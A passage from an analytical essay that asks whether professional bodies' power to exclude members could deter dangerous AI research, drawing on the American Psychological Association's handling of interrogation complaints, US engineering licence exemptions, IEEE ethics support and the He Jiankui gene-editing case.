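The psychologist James Mitchell helped run the CIA's "enhanced interrogation" programme as a contractor. Days after the task force met, the New Yorker reported that in 2002 Mitchell had called for rougher treatment of a prisoner. A complaint against Mitchell and others reached the Ethics Office that September. The complainant told Hoffman and colleagues that staff had tried to discourage her from filing it.

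A search of the membership records found three people named James Mitchell. Nobody checked whether any of them was the psychologist in the article, although one was. The office never wrote to Mitchell. He resigned from the association in June 2006, nine months after the complaint arrived, and was no longer subject to its rules.

During those months the association's leaders were promising to punish any member who had taken part in abuse. *Psychologists Demand Accountability for Torture from APA Ethics Committee* (Harvard Human Rights Clinic, 2012) quotes one such promise, made by Gerald Koocher, then the association's president, less than two weeks before Mitchell left. In 2007, after Mitchell had left, Behnke told a newspaper that Mitchell was not a member.

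Mitchell told Hoffman and colleagues that he had not known of any complaint and had left because he thought the association had become too political. If that is true, the prospect of expulsion played no part even in his resignation, and it's hard to see how it could have deterred the work itself. The CIA paid Mitchell's company $81 million, according to a Senate report that Eidelson cites. In the deterrence inequality, that gain would far outweigh the loss of a membership he gave up voluntarily, even if expulsion had been certain.

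### The complaint against John Leso

John Leso, an army psychologist, was stationed at Guantánamo from mid-2002 to January 2003. In October 2002 he and a psychiatrist, Paul Burney, wrote a memo proposing three levels of pressure on prisoners. At the mildest level, an interrogator might tell a prisoner that he would stay at Guantánamo forever unless he cooperated. The second level included stress positions, isolation for up to 30 days and going without food for up to 12 hours. The third included daily 20-hour interrogations, exposure to cold until the prisoner shivered, and scenarios meant to convince him that he might die.

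Leso and Burney also warned in the memo that these techniques could cause lasting harm and that building rapport worked better. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved most of the proposals in December 2002. Interrogators used many of them on one prisoner, Mohammed al-Qahtani, and the official who oversaw Guantánamo's military commissions later concluded that this treatment was torture. A leaked log showed that Leso was present for part of it.

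In June 2005 Ronald Levant, then the association's president, asked Behnke whether the Ethics Committee should act on press reports about Leso. Behnke answered that Leso was not a member, although Leso had been one since 1996. In 2006 the Ethics Office decided to open an inquiry on its own initiative, but Behnke stopped the letter notifying Leso, and the office closed the matter in August 2007.

By then two psychologists, Alice Shaw and Trudy Bond, had taken up the case. Bond says she first sent her complaint in April 2007, but the office stamped it as received in February 2008. The office handled the two complaints together and never went beyond a "preliminary investigation". The full Ethics Committee never considered the evidence, and on 31 December 2013 the office told Bond that it had closed the case.

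APA's board defended the decision as a matter of due process (APA, 2014). It said that the complainants had no firsthand knowledge, that much of the evidence was secret, and that the association had kept the case open for years in the hope that more would come out. The file ran to about 2,000 pages, and all six people who reviewed the case, including two chairs of the Ethics Committee, reached the same conclusion. The association gave further reasons in its letter to Bond, and Eidelson answered them one by one.

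| The association's reasons | Eidelson's reply |
|---|---|
| Primary sources did not show that Leso had probably broken the code. | The association never disputed the Senate's account of the memo. "More likely than not" is a low standard of proof. |
| Reviewers who could see classified files found no wrongdoing. | They may have had conflicts of interest, or may not have known the ethics code. |
| Leso argued against abusive techniques and warned of harm. | The memo still recommended those techniques for some prisoners. Good deeds do not cancel a violation. |
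| Leso was early in a career, had not asked for the role and was under pressure from the top of the government. | The code applies equally to everyone. Pressure might justify a milder penalty, but it doesn't justify keeping the case from the committee. |
| In 2002 the military had no standard procedure for the role, and the association had no policy on interrogations. | The association says it has prohibited torture since 1986. |
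| Leso sought advice from a colleague. | Leso consulted an army psychologist in order to learn about interrogation techniques. |

The association's point about proof is reasonable for what happened in the interrogation room, because no outsider was there and Leso told the Ethics Office that the law forbade any comment on interrogations. The point is much weaker for the memo, because a Senate committee had described its contents in detail in 2008.

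Internal documents suggest that, apart from the problem of proof, the staff doubted whether what Leso had proposed was an offence at all. The deputy director of the Ethics Office, who recommended closing the case, wrote that sleep deprivation, isolation and withholding food might not be cruel or degrading, depending on their length and intensity. The best argument for Leso is that a superior had ordered the memo, that it included objections, and that the code in force in 2002 only required a psychologist whose orders conflicted with it to try to resolve the conflict. The committee might have accepted that defence if it had heard the case.

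### Licensing boards and courts

Critics also turned to the bodies that could take away a psychologist's licence. In 2010 the Center for Justice and Accountability (CJA), a human rights group, filed a complaint against Leso with New York's licensing authority on behalf of the psychologist Steven Reisner. The authority dismissed it without investigating. CJA and the New York Civil Liberties Union then asked a state court to review the allegations, but the court dismissed the case on a procedural ground in 2011.

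New York's refusal to investigate also delayed the association's own case. The Ethics Office had suspended its review in December 2010 because licensing boards have more resources and authority to investigate, so it was waiting for evidence from a state investigation that never took place.

The association later handled a complaint against Reisner much faster. In 2017 someone accused Reisner of exceeding the limits of professional competence by criticising psychologists who worked with the military. Reisner had to reply, and the committee dismissed the complaint about a month later. Behnke had left by then, so the difference may partly reflect a change of staff. Public statements are also much easier to judge than an officer's conduct in a secret interrogation.

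### The Hoffman report and its critics

In November 2014, after the journalist James Risen published a book accusing the association of complicity in torture, its board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. Hoffman's team interviewed 148 people and read a large number of emails. Their report came out in July 2015.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that Behnke and other officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the association's ethical guidelines as loose as the department wanted. For three years after the task force met, Behnke regularly cleared the association's positions and public statements with a senior army psychologist. The officials' main motive was to win favour with a department that had done a great deal for psychology as a profession, but they also wanted good publicity and room for the profession to grow. Hoffman and colleagues found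 no evidence that the officials knew of the CIA's programme, but concluded that the officials had good reason to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out. They also concluded that the Ethics Office had handled complaints in a way that protected psychologists in national security work.

The association dismissed Behnke and announced that its chief executive and deputy chief executive would retire. Its communications director resigned.

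Behnke and four other psychologists named in the report denied wrongdoing and filed defamation suits against Hoffman and the association, according to The Intercept's *Psychologists Vote Not to Return to Guantánamo*. Sally Harvey, a retired army colonel, chaired a group of military psychologists that published a rebuttal of the report in 2015. In *Hoffman Report's flaws should be acknowledged* (2020), she argues that Hoffman had documents and witness statements that contradicted the main findings, and that critics had spent a decade filing complaints against military psychologists without proving any of them. She also objects that the board rehired Hoffman to review the disputed findings, and that the review never appeared.

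Asking investigators to review their own work was a poor way to settle the dispute. No complaint succeeded, but that doesn't show the accusations were false, because neither New York's licensing authority nor the association's full committee examined the evidence against Leso. The dispute is mostly about motives. In a 2014 statement, the association confirmed that it had closed the Leso case without bringing charges and had depended on evidence gathered by others. An honest Ethics Office with the same habits and powers might have reached the same result.

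### The ban and the general's order

In August 2015 the association's council voted overwhelmingly to keep psychologists out of national security interrogations, as APA Division 16's *COR Action Regarding Interrogations* (2015) reports. The new policy also barred them from treating prisoners at sites that the United Nations considers in breach of human rights law, including Guantánamo, though they could still treat soldiers there. The only exception was for psychologists working directly for the prisoner or for a human rights organisation, but the military does not let civilian psychologists in.

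In December 2015 General John Kelly, whose command was responsible for Guantánamo, ordered psychologists to stop working with detainees. Six psychologists served there at a time, according to the Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy*. They stopped observing interviews with prisoners and advising on prisoners' behaviour, and they left the prison's mental health unit, where psychiatrists, nurses and navy medics replaced them. Officials said the order would protect psychologists from losing their licences, since many states use the association's code in licensing.

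This is employer compliance, meaning that an employer changes its own practice because a professional body has forbidden its members to take part. The Pentagon complied unwillingly. Roll Call's *Pentagon Wants Psychologists to End Ban on Interrogation Role* reports that in January 2016 a senior official, Brad Carson, asked the association to reconsider its "blanket prohibition". In *Coalition Responds to DoD Letter to APA*, the Coalition for Ethical Psychology urged the association to refuse, pointing out that the association had recently asked President Obama to keep psychologists out of any interrogation or detention setting that might conflict with its code.

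In August 2018, military psychologists proposed that the council allow them to work at such sites in a health care role. Harvey, who helped write the proposal, said it was meant to give detainees access to psychological treatment if they wanted it. This was a serious argument, because the ban had taken one group of therapists away from people who had been in prison for more than a decade.

Opponents replied that detainees who had survived torture did not trust military psychologists. They could also cite a 2011 report in which a retired general found that medical staff routinely failed to diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder in detainees. In an earlier memo, the proposal's supporters had also asked for a role in "humane interrogations", which made opponents more suspicious. The Intercept reports that the council rejected the proposal by two to one.

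### Why a rule succeeded where complaints had failed

The complaint against Leso required proof of what one officer had done in secret. The ban made the posting itself a breach, so nobody had to prove what a psychologist said or did in the interrogation room. The military assigned these psychologists, so it could tell immediately which of them were at risk.

The ban also left the decision to the employer. Someone like Mitchell could leave the association and keep working for the CIA. But Kelly needed licensed psychologists willing to serve at Guantánamo, and they were volunteers with careers to protect. A single order from Kelly removed them all from detainee work, regardless of how much each valued membership.

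The risk to their licences was uncertain. Eidelson wrote in 2015 that no American psychologist had been sanctioned for breaking the profession's do-no-harm principles in the "war on terror", and New York had refused to investigate Leso. Kelly still thought the threat serious enough to act on. North Carolina's prison department had reacted similarly in 2007, when the state's medical board warned doctors not to assist at executions. Both employers responded to a clear rule and a possible loss of licences before any board had punished anyone.

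But the ban was easy for the military to obey. Obama had prohibited abusive interrogation techniques in 2009, and by 2015 the military said it conducted only voluntary interviews at Guantánamo. Other staff could take over the treatment of prisoners. So the ban changed what the military did, but it did not have to stop an interrogation programme that the government still considered vital.

If an employer still wants the work done, a ban by one profession can send it to another with looser rules. Eidelson writes that in 2006 the American Psychiatric Association told psychiatrists to stop helping interrogators, and the Defense Department soon announced that it would go on using psychologists. According to the Miami Herald, Bush administration officials saw the psychologists' association as more supportive.

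A written rule may not be enough either. In 2008 members of the psychologists' association passed a resolution against working in places that hold people in violation of international law, yet psychologists were still at Guantánamo seven years later. It is hard to say why that changed in 2015. The Hoffman report had caused a scandal and led to the removal of the officials who had protected military psychologists, and the military now believed that psychologists' licences were at stake.

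A strict rule in 2002 or 2005 might have restrained the interrogations when they were at their worst. Hoffman and colleagues report that another psychologist gave Mitchell an opinion on ethics and interrogations that ruled out almost nothing. They think a stricter opinion might have affected the government's decisions, though they could not be sure. The Justice Department judged the CIA's programme legal partly because health professionals were monitoring it. Defense officials also worked for years to keep the association's rules loose, which suggests they did not expect to be able to ignore strict ones. The government needed psychologists for the respectability they gave the programme as well as for their skills.

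The method would work poorly on a company whose staff are not licensed. Kelly said he complied because psychologists' credentials were at risk, and a frontier lab would have no such reason to withdraw its researchers from a project.

### Sending complaints elsewhere

In 2018 the association largely stopped hearing ethics complaints. *The American Psychological Association Outsources Adjudication of Ethics Complaints* (Pope, 2018) quotes the association's announcement that it would accept a complaint about a member only if no other body could hear it. The association said it lacks the investigative powers of government bodies and others.

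The Leso case supports that reason, since the association had spent years waiting for governments and courts to produce evidence it had no power to demand. But the case also shows that another body that can investigate may choose not to. Under the new policy, Bond's complaint would presumably have gone to New York's licensing authority, which had dismissed Reisner's complaint without investigating it.

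Kenneth Pope, a former chair of the Ethics Committee who had resigned from the association over its ethical stance, objects that other bodies will apply their own standards. A company's human resources department could decide whether the company's demands on a psychologist were ethical. The military chain of command could settle a complaint about Guantánamo, and a government could judge whether its own laws conflicted with the profession's duties. In each example, the employer or state whose instructions led to the complaint would also judge the psychologist.

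State licensing boards are more independent of a psychologist's employer, but Pope notes that many of them have not adopted the association's current code. For instance, the code forbids sex with a former patient in the first two years after therapy ends, but some states may have no law against it. This also weakens the threat behind the 2015 ban, because a board is less likely to punish a psychologist for breaking a rule its state has never adopted, and Kelly withdrew psychologists because he feared what state boards might do to them.

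## Engineers: why licensing rarely reaches company employees

Unlike the psychologists at Guantánamo, most American engineers have no licence that could be revoked. Engineering is the closest precedent for AI research because engineers do technical work, mostly for companies, and their mistakes can kill strangers. Every US state has a licensing law for engineers, but each also exempts large groups of them, often because of who employs them.

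### What a licensed engineer answers for

A licensed engineer in the United States holds the title Professional Engineer (PE). Getting the licence normally takes an accredited four-year degree, four years of experience under a PE, and two exams. Only a PE may submit engineering plans to a public authority for approval or seal work for clients, according to *The Future of Professional Engineering* (2018), a task force report for the National Society of Professional Engineers. A state licensing board can discipline a PE who fails to put public safety first, including by revoking the licence.

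The licensing system depends on "responsible charge". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, defines this as the degree of control an engineer must keep over engineering decisions, whether by making them or by supervising the people who do. The engineer in responsible charge stamps the plans with a personal seal and is accountable for them, but unlicensed staff can do most of the calculating and drawing.

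Where the law requires an engineer's seal, the threat of exclusion is much more credible. Hundreds of people may work on a large project, but the seal shows whose licence is at stake, so a board doesn't have to work out afterwards who made the decision. The engineer can also stop the work by refusing to sign, unless a manager finds another licensed engineer willing to take the same risk.

### How companies won an exemption

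Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, because the state engineer found that most of the maps people submitted with irrigation permits were inaccurate. The American Society of Civil Engineers at first opposed such laws and helped defeat them in four states, according to *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023). Disasters such as the failure of California's St Francis Dam in 1928 changed legislators' minds, and 43 of the 48 states had a law by 1940.

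In about 1940, companies began a campaign to exempt their own employees from licensing laws, without trying to repeal the laws themselves. They argued that a company already protected the public by taking responsibility for its engineers' work and being liable for their negligence. Most state legislatures agreed and adopted what is called the industrial exemption, which lets engineers employed by certain companies work without a licence.

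Golden's *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* (2017) mentions another account of the exemption's origin, that it was a compromise to soften industry's resistance to the original licensing laws. Both accounts are probably partly right. According to Swenty and Swenty, the national council of licensing boards has opposed the industrial exemption since 1937, so some exemptions must be older than the campaign. But most states already had licensing laws by 1940, and exemptions multiplied after that.

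Companies have also blocked attempts to narrow the exemption in Louisiana in 1993 and to abolish it in Texas in 2003, according to NSPE's task force. The Louisiana Engineering Society still had a subcommittee looking into the state's exemption in February 2025 (LES, 2025).

Many engineers are content with the exemption. The task force says engineers in industry have little personal reason to want change, since they avoid difficult exams and their employers take responsibility for their work. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers supports the exemption, partly because many companies operate in several states with different licensing rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers recommends a licence for anyone in responsible charge, except where state law allows otherwise. The engineering societies' codes of ethics all put public safety first, but the societies don't agree that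 working without a licence violates that principle.

### How much work needs no licence

Swenty and Swenty read the licensing laws and rules in force in January 2023 and found 49 different exemptions. States had 13.7 on average, ranging from 3 in Arkansas to 26 in Virginia. Some exemptions cover whole industries, while others are trivial, such as one state's exemption for people who design golf courses.

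| Who is exempt | Number of states |
|---|---|
| People working directly for a PE | 46 |
| Manufacturing engineers | 38 |
| Defence, space and aerospace staff | 38 |
| Aircraft manufacturers under federal aviation authority | 36 |
| Federal employees | 34 |
| Private utility staff | 32 |
| Research and development staff | 15 |

The exemption for people working under a PE is harmless, because a licensed engineer still answers for the work. Under the industrial exemptions, there may be no such engineer. Only 15 states exempt research and development by name, but the broader exemption for manufacturing may cover a manufacturer's researchers. Federal employees are generally exempt even in states whose laws don't mention them, because courts have held that state licensing laws don't bind the federal government. Some agencies require licences anyway, as the Army Corps of Engineers does for its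 more senior engineering posts.

NSPE's task force estimated in 2018 that only 15–20% of engineering graduates ever become licensed, and it blamed the exemption in part. According to a 1978 figure, 30% of about a million practising engineers had a licence. The two figures don't prove a decline, since the first counts graduates and the second counts working engineers. By either figure, a large majority of engineers are outside the authority of any licensing board.

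How often boards revoke licences makes no difference to these engineers, because the loss from exclusion, L in the deterrence inequality, is zero for someone who has no licence. L may be small even for a licensed engineer at an exempt company, whose outside option after losing the licence would be to legally keep the same job at the same salary.

The people most exposed to licensing boards are often self-employed. In 2019 an Arizona engineer, Greg Mills, sued the state's licensing board, which had pursued him for designing and testing electronic circuits without a licence. According to the Institute for Justice (2019), a law firm that represented him and opposes much licensing, Arizona allows unlicensed engineers to do such work as full-time employees of a manufacturer, but Mills's small firm made only prototypes. If this description of the law is right, Arizona regulated a one-person consultancy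 more strictly than a large manufacturer.

### Can company liability replace a licence?

Companies have a serious case for supervising their own engineers. A company that has to pay for the harm its products cause has good reason to hire careful engineers and check their work. It also sees that work every day and can dismiss a careless engineer in a week, while a licensing board usually hears about an engineer only after someone complains.

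Liability and licensing can coexist. Hospitals pay damages for negligence, and their doctors still need licences. NSPE's task force proposed a similar arrangement for industry, in which the employer would remain financially responsible for its decisions and a licensed engineer would supervise the design.

Liability also has gaps that a licence might fill. A company may decide that paying for an accident is cheaper than preventing it. In Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (2022), the engineer Stuart Walesh gives the example of the Ford Pinto, a car with a badly placed fuel tank. According to Walesh, Ford knew that it could remove the risk of explosion for $11 a car but judged that settling claims would cost less. A company also cannot pay out more than it is worth, so once the possible harm is large enough to bankrupt it, any further harm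 adds nothing to what it stands to lose. This seriously weakens liability as a deterrent to dangerous AI research, where the worst outcomes could far exceed any company's assets.

Boeing, for example, paid after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a settlement with the Justice Department, as Walesh reports in Machine Design's *Getting Rid of Engineering Licensing-Exemption Law* (2022). The sum included a $500 million fund for the victims' families, or about $1.45 million for each person killed.

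Professional discipline could have done little in the 737 MAX case. Boeing said its engineers had reported that aircraft design, including that of the MAX, didn't require licensed professional engineers. A licensing board could therefore have acted only against engineers who held a licence, and in most states losing it would not have stopped them from designing aircraft. Federal prosecutors charged a former Boeing chief technical pilot with deceiving regulators about the aircraft, but a jury acquitted the pilot in 2022.

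Walesh believes that PEs in responsible charge could well have prevented the crashes, but this is hard to establish. Aircraft makers are exempt from the licensing requirement, but the Federal Aviation Administration still has to approve each design, and that safeguard failed. Walesh concedes that nobody has yet shown statistically that exemptions cause deaths, and that disasters also happen when PEs are in charge. He relies on judgement and a list of accidents at exempt organisations, which can't show how much difference a licence makes without a comparison with similar organisations that did use PEs.

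Of the cases on Walesh's list, the space shuttle Challenger best supports requiring an engineer's seal. Before the 1986 launch, a lead engineer at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could damage the gaskets in the shuttle's rockets. Managers rejected the advice and told the engineer to think like a manager. Seven astronauts died. The company did not need the engineer's consent to go ahead. A rule requiring an engineer's seal would at least have forced the managers to find an engineer willing to risk their licence by approving the launch.

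### The Massachusetts gas explosions

Massachusetts narrowed its exemption after a gas disaster. On 13 September 2018, Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron main in the Merrimack Valley. Nobody had moved the sensing lines, small pipes that connected the old main to the regulators controlling pressure in the local network, to the new main. When a crew disconnected the old main, its pressure fell, and the regulators opened fully to compensate, sending high-pressure gas into people's homes. The explosions and fires killed one person and sent 21 to hospital, according to Boykin (2019), in *Emergency Response*.

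Massachusetts exempted utilities from licensing at the time. The engineer who signed the project's documents had a degree but too little experience to take the final licensing exam. The NTSB concluded that a full review by every relevant department and a professional engineer's seal would probably have caught the mistake.

However, two employees of Columbia Gas's parent company, NiSource, held PE licences, and their jobs required them to review and sign off on the project. Neither was in responsible charge or had to stamp the plans. Other checks failed too. The department that maintained the regulators took no part in the reviews, and the electronic records left out the sensing lines. A construction leader who had emailed about the need to move the lines signed all three reviews without objecting. So employing licensed engineers was not enough to prevent the accident. An engineer whose own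 licence depended on the plans would plausibly have asked where the sensing lines were, but we can't tell from this accident.

In November 2018 the NTSB recommended that Massachusetts end its exemption for public utilities, and on 31 December the governor signed *An Act Further Providing for the Safety of the Commonwealth’s Natural Gas* (2018). The law is narrower than the recommendation. It requires a PE's stamp only on gas companies' engineering plans, and only for work that the state's utility regulator believes could pose "a material risk to public safety". The companies keep the plans, and the regulator can audit them.

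The regulator then had to decide which jobs were risky enough. It began in January 2019 with a short list of complex jobs and in October proposed a longer one for every operator of distribution pipelines, according to APGA (2019), a trade association for publicly owned gas utilities. ACEC/MA, which represents engineering firms in the state, reported that the final rules came in September 2021. The exemptions for other industries remained in place, and Swenty and Swenty counted 15 in Massachusetts in 2023.

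The rule that engineers must stamp plans is easy to check, like the record-keeping duties that medical boards enforce, because an auditor can see whether a plan has a stamp. A similar rule for AI might require a named person to sign the record of each required safety test. But a signature only deters if the signer can lose something by signing wrongly, and AI researchers have no licence.

NiSource went further than the Massachusetts law. In January 2019, after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB, it began requiring a PE's seal on complex projects at all its subsidiaries, including those in other states. It wrote its own definition of "complex" so that routine jobs would not need a seal, and the NTSB accepted this. The company had just caused a fatal disaster and was under federal investigation, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what other companies would do voluntarily.

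Other states moved more slowly. The NTSB asked the governors of 31 states to end their exemptions for gas pipelines and to reply within 90 days, according to NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020). ENR, a construction industry magazine, reported a board member's remark that every state requires a licence to cut hair, but 31 would let someone design a gas system without a licence or even an engineering degree. More than three years later, 32 states still exempted private utilities in some form, by Swenty and Swenty's count. The two lists use different definitions, but they don't suggest that many states repealed their exemptions.

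A new rule came much more slowly after an even larger disaster, the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. The federal government took six years to issue regulations that, among other things, require a PE to certify certain changes to a well's casing and cement. By 2019, according to Boykin, regulators were trying to reverse the requirement for PE review.

### The IEEE and engineers who object

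An engineer without a licence can still belong to a professional association. The largest for technical workers is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had more than 375,000 members in 150 countries when the ethicist Joseph Herkert wrote his encyclopedia article *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*. The IEEE disciplines members and has at times tried to protect those whose employers punished them for acting ethically.

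Such protection could matter as much as punishment, because it reduces G, the gain from misconduct in the deterrence inequality. An engineer who will lose a job for refusing dangerous work has much to gain by going along with it. If a professional association can save that job or help the engineer win compensation, a weaker threat of exclusion is enough to deter misconduct.

IEEE first tried this in the 1970s, after San Francisco's new rail system, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), dismissed three engineers who had blown the whistle. The engineers sued, and in January 1975 IEEE filed a "friend of the court" brief, a legal argument from an outside party. IEEE argued that every engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten promise to protect public safety, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract.

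In 1978 IEEE set up a committee to discipline members who broke its code of ethics and to support those who got into trouble for following it. The first person the committee supported was Virginia Edgerton, who lost her job after pointing out flaws in an emergency call system. IEEE later supported Salvador Castro, whose employer dismissed him in a dispute over a defective breathing device for infants. In both cases IEEE stepped in only after the dismissal, according to Elden (2015), in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*.

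In 1996 IEEE opened an ethics hotline, which could have reached engineers earlier. Callers reported falsified quality tests and design flaws that might endanger the public. IEEE's executive committee suspended the hotline in 1997, after less than a year, and then rejected its own task force's advice to reopen it. A new bylaw barred the ethics committee from advising individuals or inviting complaints. In 2005 the board added a line to the committee's manual saying that the committee "shall not be involved in employee-employer disputes". A senior staff member told Elden that this covered ethical disputes as well as ordinary labour disputes.

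The board never published its reasons, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, by Elden and other members who want the support restored. Elden suspects that board members wanted to protect employers. Herkert also thinks that business interests have long had great influence in IEEE, starting with the electric utilities that dominated one of its predecessors. Both are critics of the decision. A more innocent explanation is that IEEE, like the American Psychological Association, can't force anyone to hand over documents, and could end up in court if it took sides in a dismissal.

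After Elden challenged the restrictions, IEEE's president, Karen Bartleson, referred them to a board committee in 2017. They were still in force when Elden's group wrote its article that year.

IEEE still disciplines members. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* reports that the board imposed a five-year suspension on a senior member with university affiliations for breaking section II.8 of its code of ethics. The notice doesn't describe the conduct, but that section covers harassment and bullying. One case can't establish what IEEE usually punishes. But it shows that the association is willing to exclude a member publicly for a personal offence, while its rules have kept it out of disputes in which an employer is accused of endangering the public.

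### The software exam that few people took

Software is the branch of engineering closest to AI, and the attempt to license it failed for lack of interest. Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing researchers and professionals, opposed licensing in 1999. It considered licensing premature because the field had no settled body of knowledge on which to test people. It also argued that a licence would give the public false assurance of competence, and that the existing Professional Engineer (PE) system, designed with civil engineers in mind, would shut out many of the best software engineers.

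NSPE, the Texas licensing board and two IEEE bodies went ahead and developed a software exam with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the PE exams. Candidates first took it in 2013, and 81 people took it over the first five annual sittings. NCEES ended the exam after the April 2019 sitting.

In April 2017 the software exam had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 55 in naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 in chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The size of the field can't explain the low number, because there are far more software engineers than naval architects. Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, said that few software graduates took even the first of the two licensing exams, and that it is hard to get people to take the exam if state boards aren't regulating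 the profession.

The ACM's objections may have discouraged some people from taking the software engineering exam, but Miller's explanation is more convincing. Chemical engineers can also work in industry without a licence, yet hundreds still took their exam, presumably because some of their work requires a PE. Software engineers who passed gained a title that hardly any employer asked for, so losing it would have mattered little. The threat of losing a voluntary AI developer's licence would probably deter nobody for the same reason.

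## Scientists: exclusion by peers where no licence exists

Most scientists, like most software engineers, work without a licence, so no licensing board can stop them from doing research. Other scientists can only refuse to publish, work with, hire or respect them. How much that hurts depends largely on who pays for the research.

### What peers can withhold

Universities hire and promote people for their published work, so a scientist whom journals turn away lacks the publications needed to get the next job. Collaborators supply equipment, samples and skills that a single laboratory rarely has. A university post brings a salary, a laboratory and students. Scientists whom their peers respect receive invitations and prizes, and colleagues review their papers and grant applications more favourably.

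A scientist with a permanent post and a grant can ignore criticism for years. Criticism becomes harder to ignore when a university dismisses the scientist or a funder stops the money, and peers influence both decisions because they sit on hiring committees and grant panels. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the approval of the university's ethics committee. He had to give up the leadership of a university division and lost grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. These penalties would not have affected a scientist with private money and no university post.

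### What a scientific society punishes

The American Physical Society (APS), a professional association with roughly 50,000 members, publishes yearly figures on ethics complaints. Its *2024 Ethics Report* lists 17 formal complaints, 31% more than the year before, of which APS dismissed 8. Its *2025 Ethics Report* lists 33, of which APS dismissed 26. So at most nine complaints in 2024 and seven in 2025 could have led to a penalty, and fewer if some ended informally or stayed open.

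The society believes more people complained because they trusted its new procedures. That may be right, but the extra complaints did not produce more cases that passed initial review.

Harassment and discrimination were the most common subjects in 2024. The reports have a separate category for research integrity, which usually means fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but none for research that is honest but dangerous. The society dismisses complaints that fall outside its scope or would not show a breach of its standards even if true, so it might well dismiss a complaint that a colleague's sound work endangered the public. The five-year suspension that IEEE, the engineers' association, announced was also for a personal offence.

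### He Jiankui and an unclear norm

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui (He is the surname), of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV needs to infect cells. The fathers in the trial had HIV, but routine sperm washing already kept them from passing it on. The editing therefore gave the girls little benefit, and it risked accidental changes elsewhere in their DNA that they could pass on to their own children. A third edited baby was born later.

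Most experts thought such an experiment premature, but the written norm was loose. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) describes a 2017 report by a committee of the US national academies, which concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria that it called "necessarily vague". The committee recommended national regulation and voluntary self-regulation rather than an international ban. Rules in many countries, including China, arguably prohibited the experiment, but some of the wording was unclear.

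He Jiankui knew the norm. At a small meeting in California in January 2017, he said that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, he asked a hospital ethics committee in Shenzhen for approval to do so. After the news broke, he told the organisers of a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong that he had complied with all the criteria in the American report and a similar British one.

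The historian Benjamin Hurlbut blames the committee for failing to draw a clear line. Richard Hynes, who helped write the committee's report, answers that nothing in it gave He any licence. Alta Charo, who also helped write it, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. Charo may be right about He, who was willing to proceed in secret. But he also needed a clinic, fertility doctors and volunteers, and the forms he showed them included an ethics approval. A flat prohibition would have made that approval harder to obtain or believe.

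### Sixty people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's public relations adviser, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing before it became public. The list included scientists in China and the United States, business executives and at least one Chinese politician.

Several objected. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the academies' report, spent at least half an hour telling He why the experiment was wrong, then did nothing more because he assumed the argument had worked. By then He had already tried to start one pregnancy. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello told him that he was risking a child's health and asked not to be told more. Stephen Quake, in whose Stanford laboratory He had trained, advised him against the experiment and urged him to get ethical approval, but congratulated him when a woman became pregnant. Steve Lombardi, a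 former biotech executive, warned him to deal with the ethics but also arranged for about half a dozen investment groups to hear his plans for a company offering "genetic medical tourism".

None of these people stopped him or made the plan public. A reporter for MIT Technology Review exposed it after finding a description that He had posted in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. In terms of the deterrence inequality, detection by the people closest to He was nearly certain, but the chance of exclusion remained tiny because nobody told a body that could act. William Hurlbut, Benjamin's father and a Stanford bioethicist who had tried to dissuade He, said it hadn't been clear to people what to do. They had no obvious place to report a foreign scientist who might be about to break a vague norm.

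He also seems to have misjudged the reward. His application to the hospital compared the project with test-tube fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize. Bill Efcavitch, an adviser to He's company, thought He was far more likely to become a demon than a hero, and asked why he would risk his career. If He wanted other scientists' admiration, the threat of losing it should have been powerful. But he heard the objections one at a time and in private, and some of the objectors went on helping him.

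### What peers did and what the state did

Scientists condemned the research immediately. More than 100 in China signed a declaration calling it "crazy", and David Baltimore, who co-chaired the Hong Kong summit, told He Jiankui that self-regulation had failed because of a lack of transparency. He Jiankui's university said it had known nothing about the work. Fortune (2023) reports that the university fired him in January 2019, and that a court sentenced him that December to three years in prison for "illegal medical practices".

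| What He lost | Who took it away | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Journals | The full results never appeared |
| University post | A public university | No academic affiliation in 2025 |
| Freedom and 3 million yuan (about $430,000) | A criminal court | Released in April 2022 |
| Hong Kong visa | Hong Kong's government | Revoked in 2023 |
| Trust of other scientists | Peers | Still a pariah in 2025 |

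It is unclear how much of this his peers caused. The university dismissed He two months after the scientists' protests, in the same month that a provincial investigation found against him, so it may have been following the government. Chinese authorities also barred him for life from assisted reproduction work and from applying for public research grants. Any Chinese university that hired him afterwards would have had to support his research without those grants, the usual source of funding.

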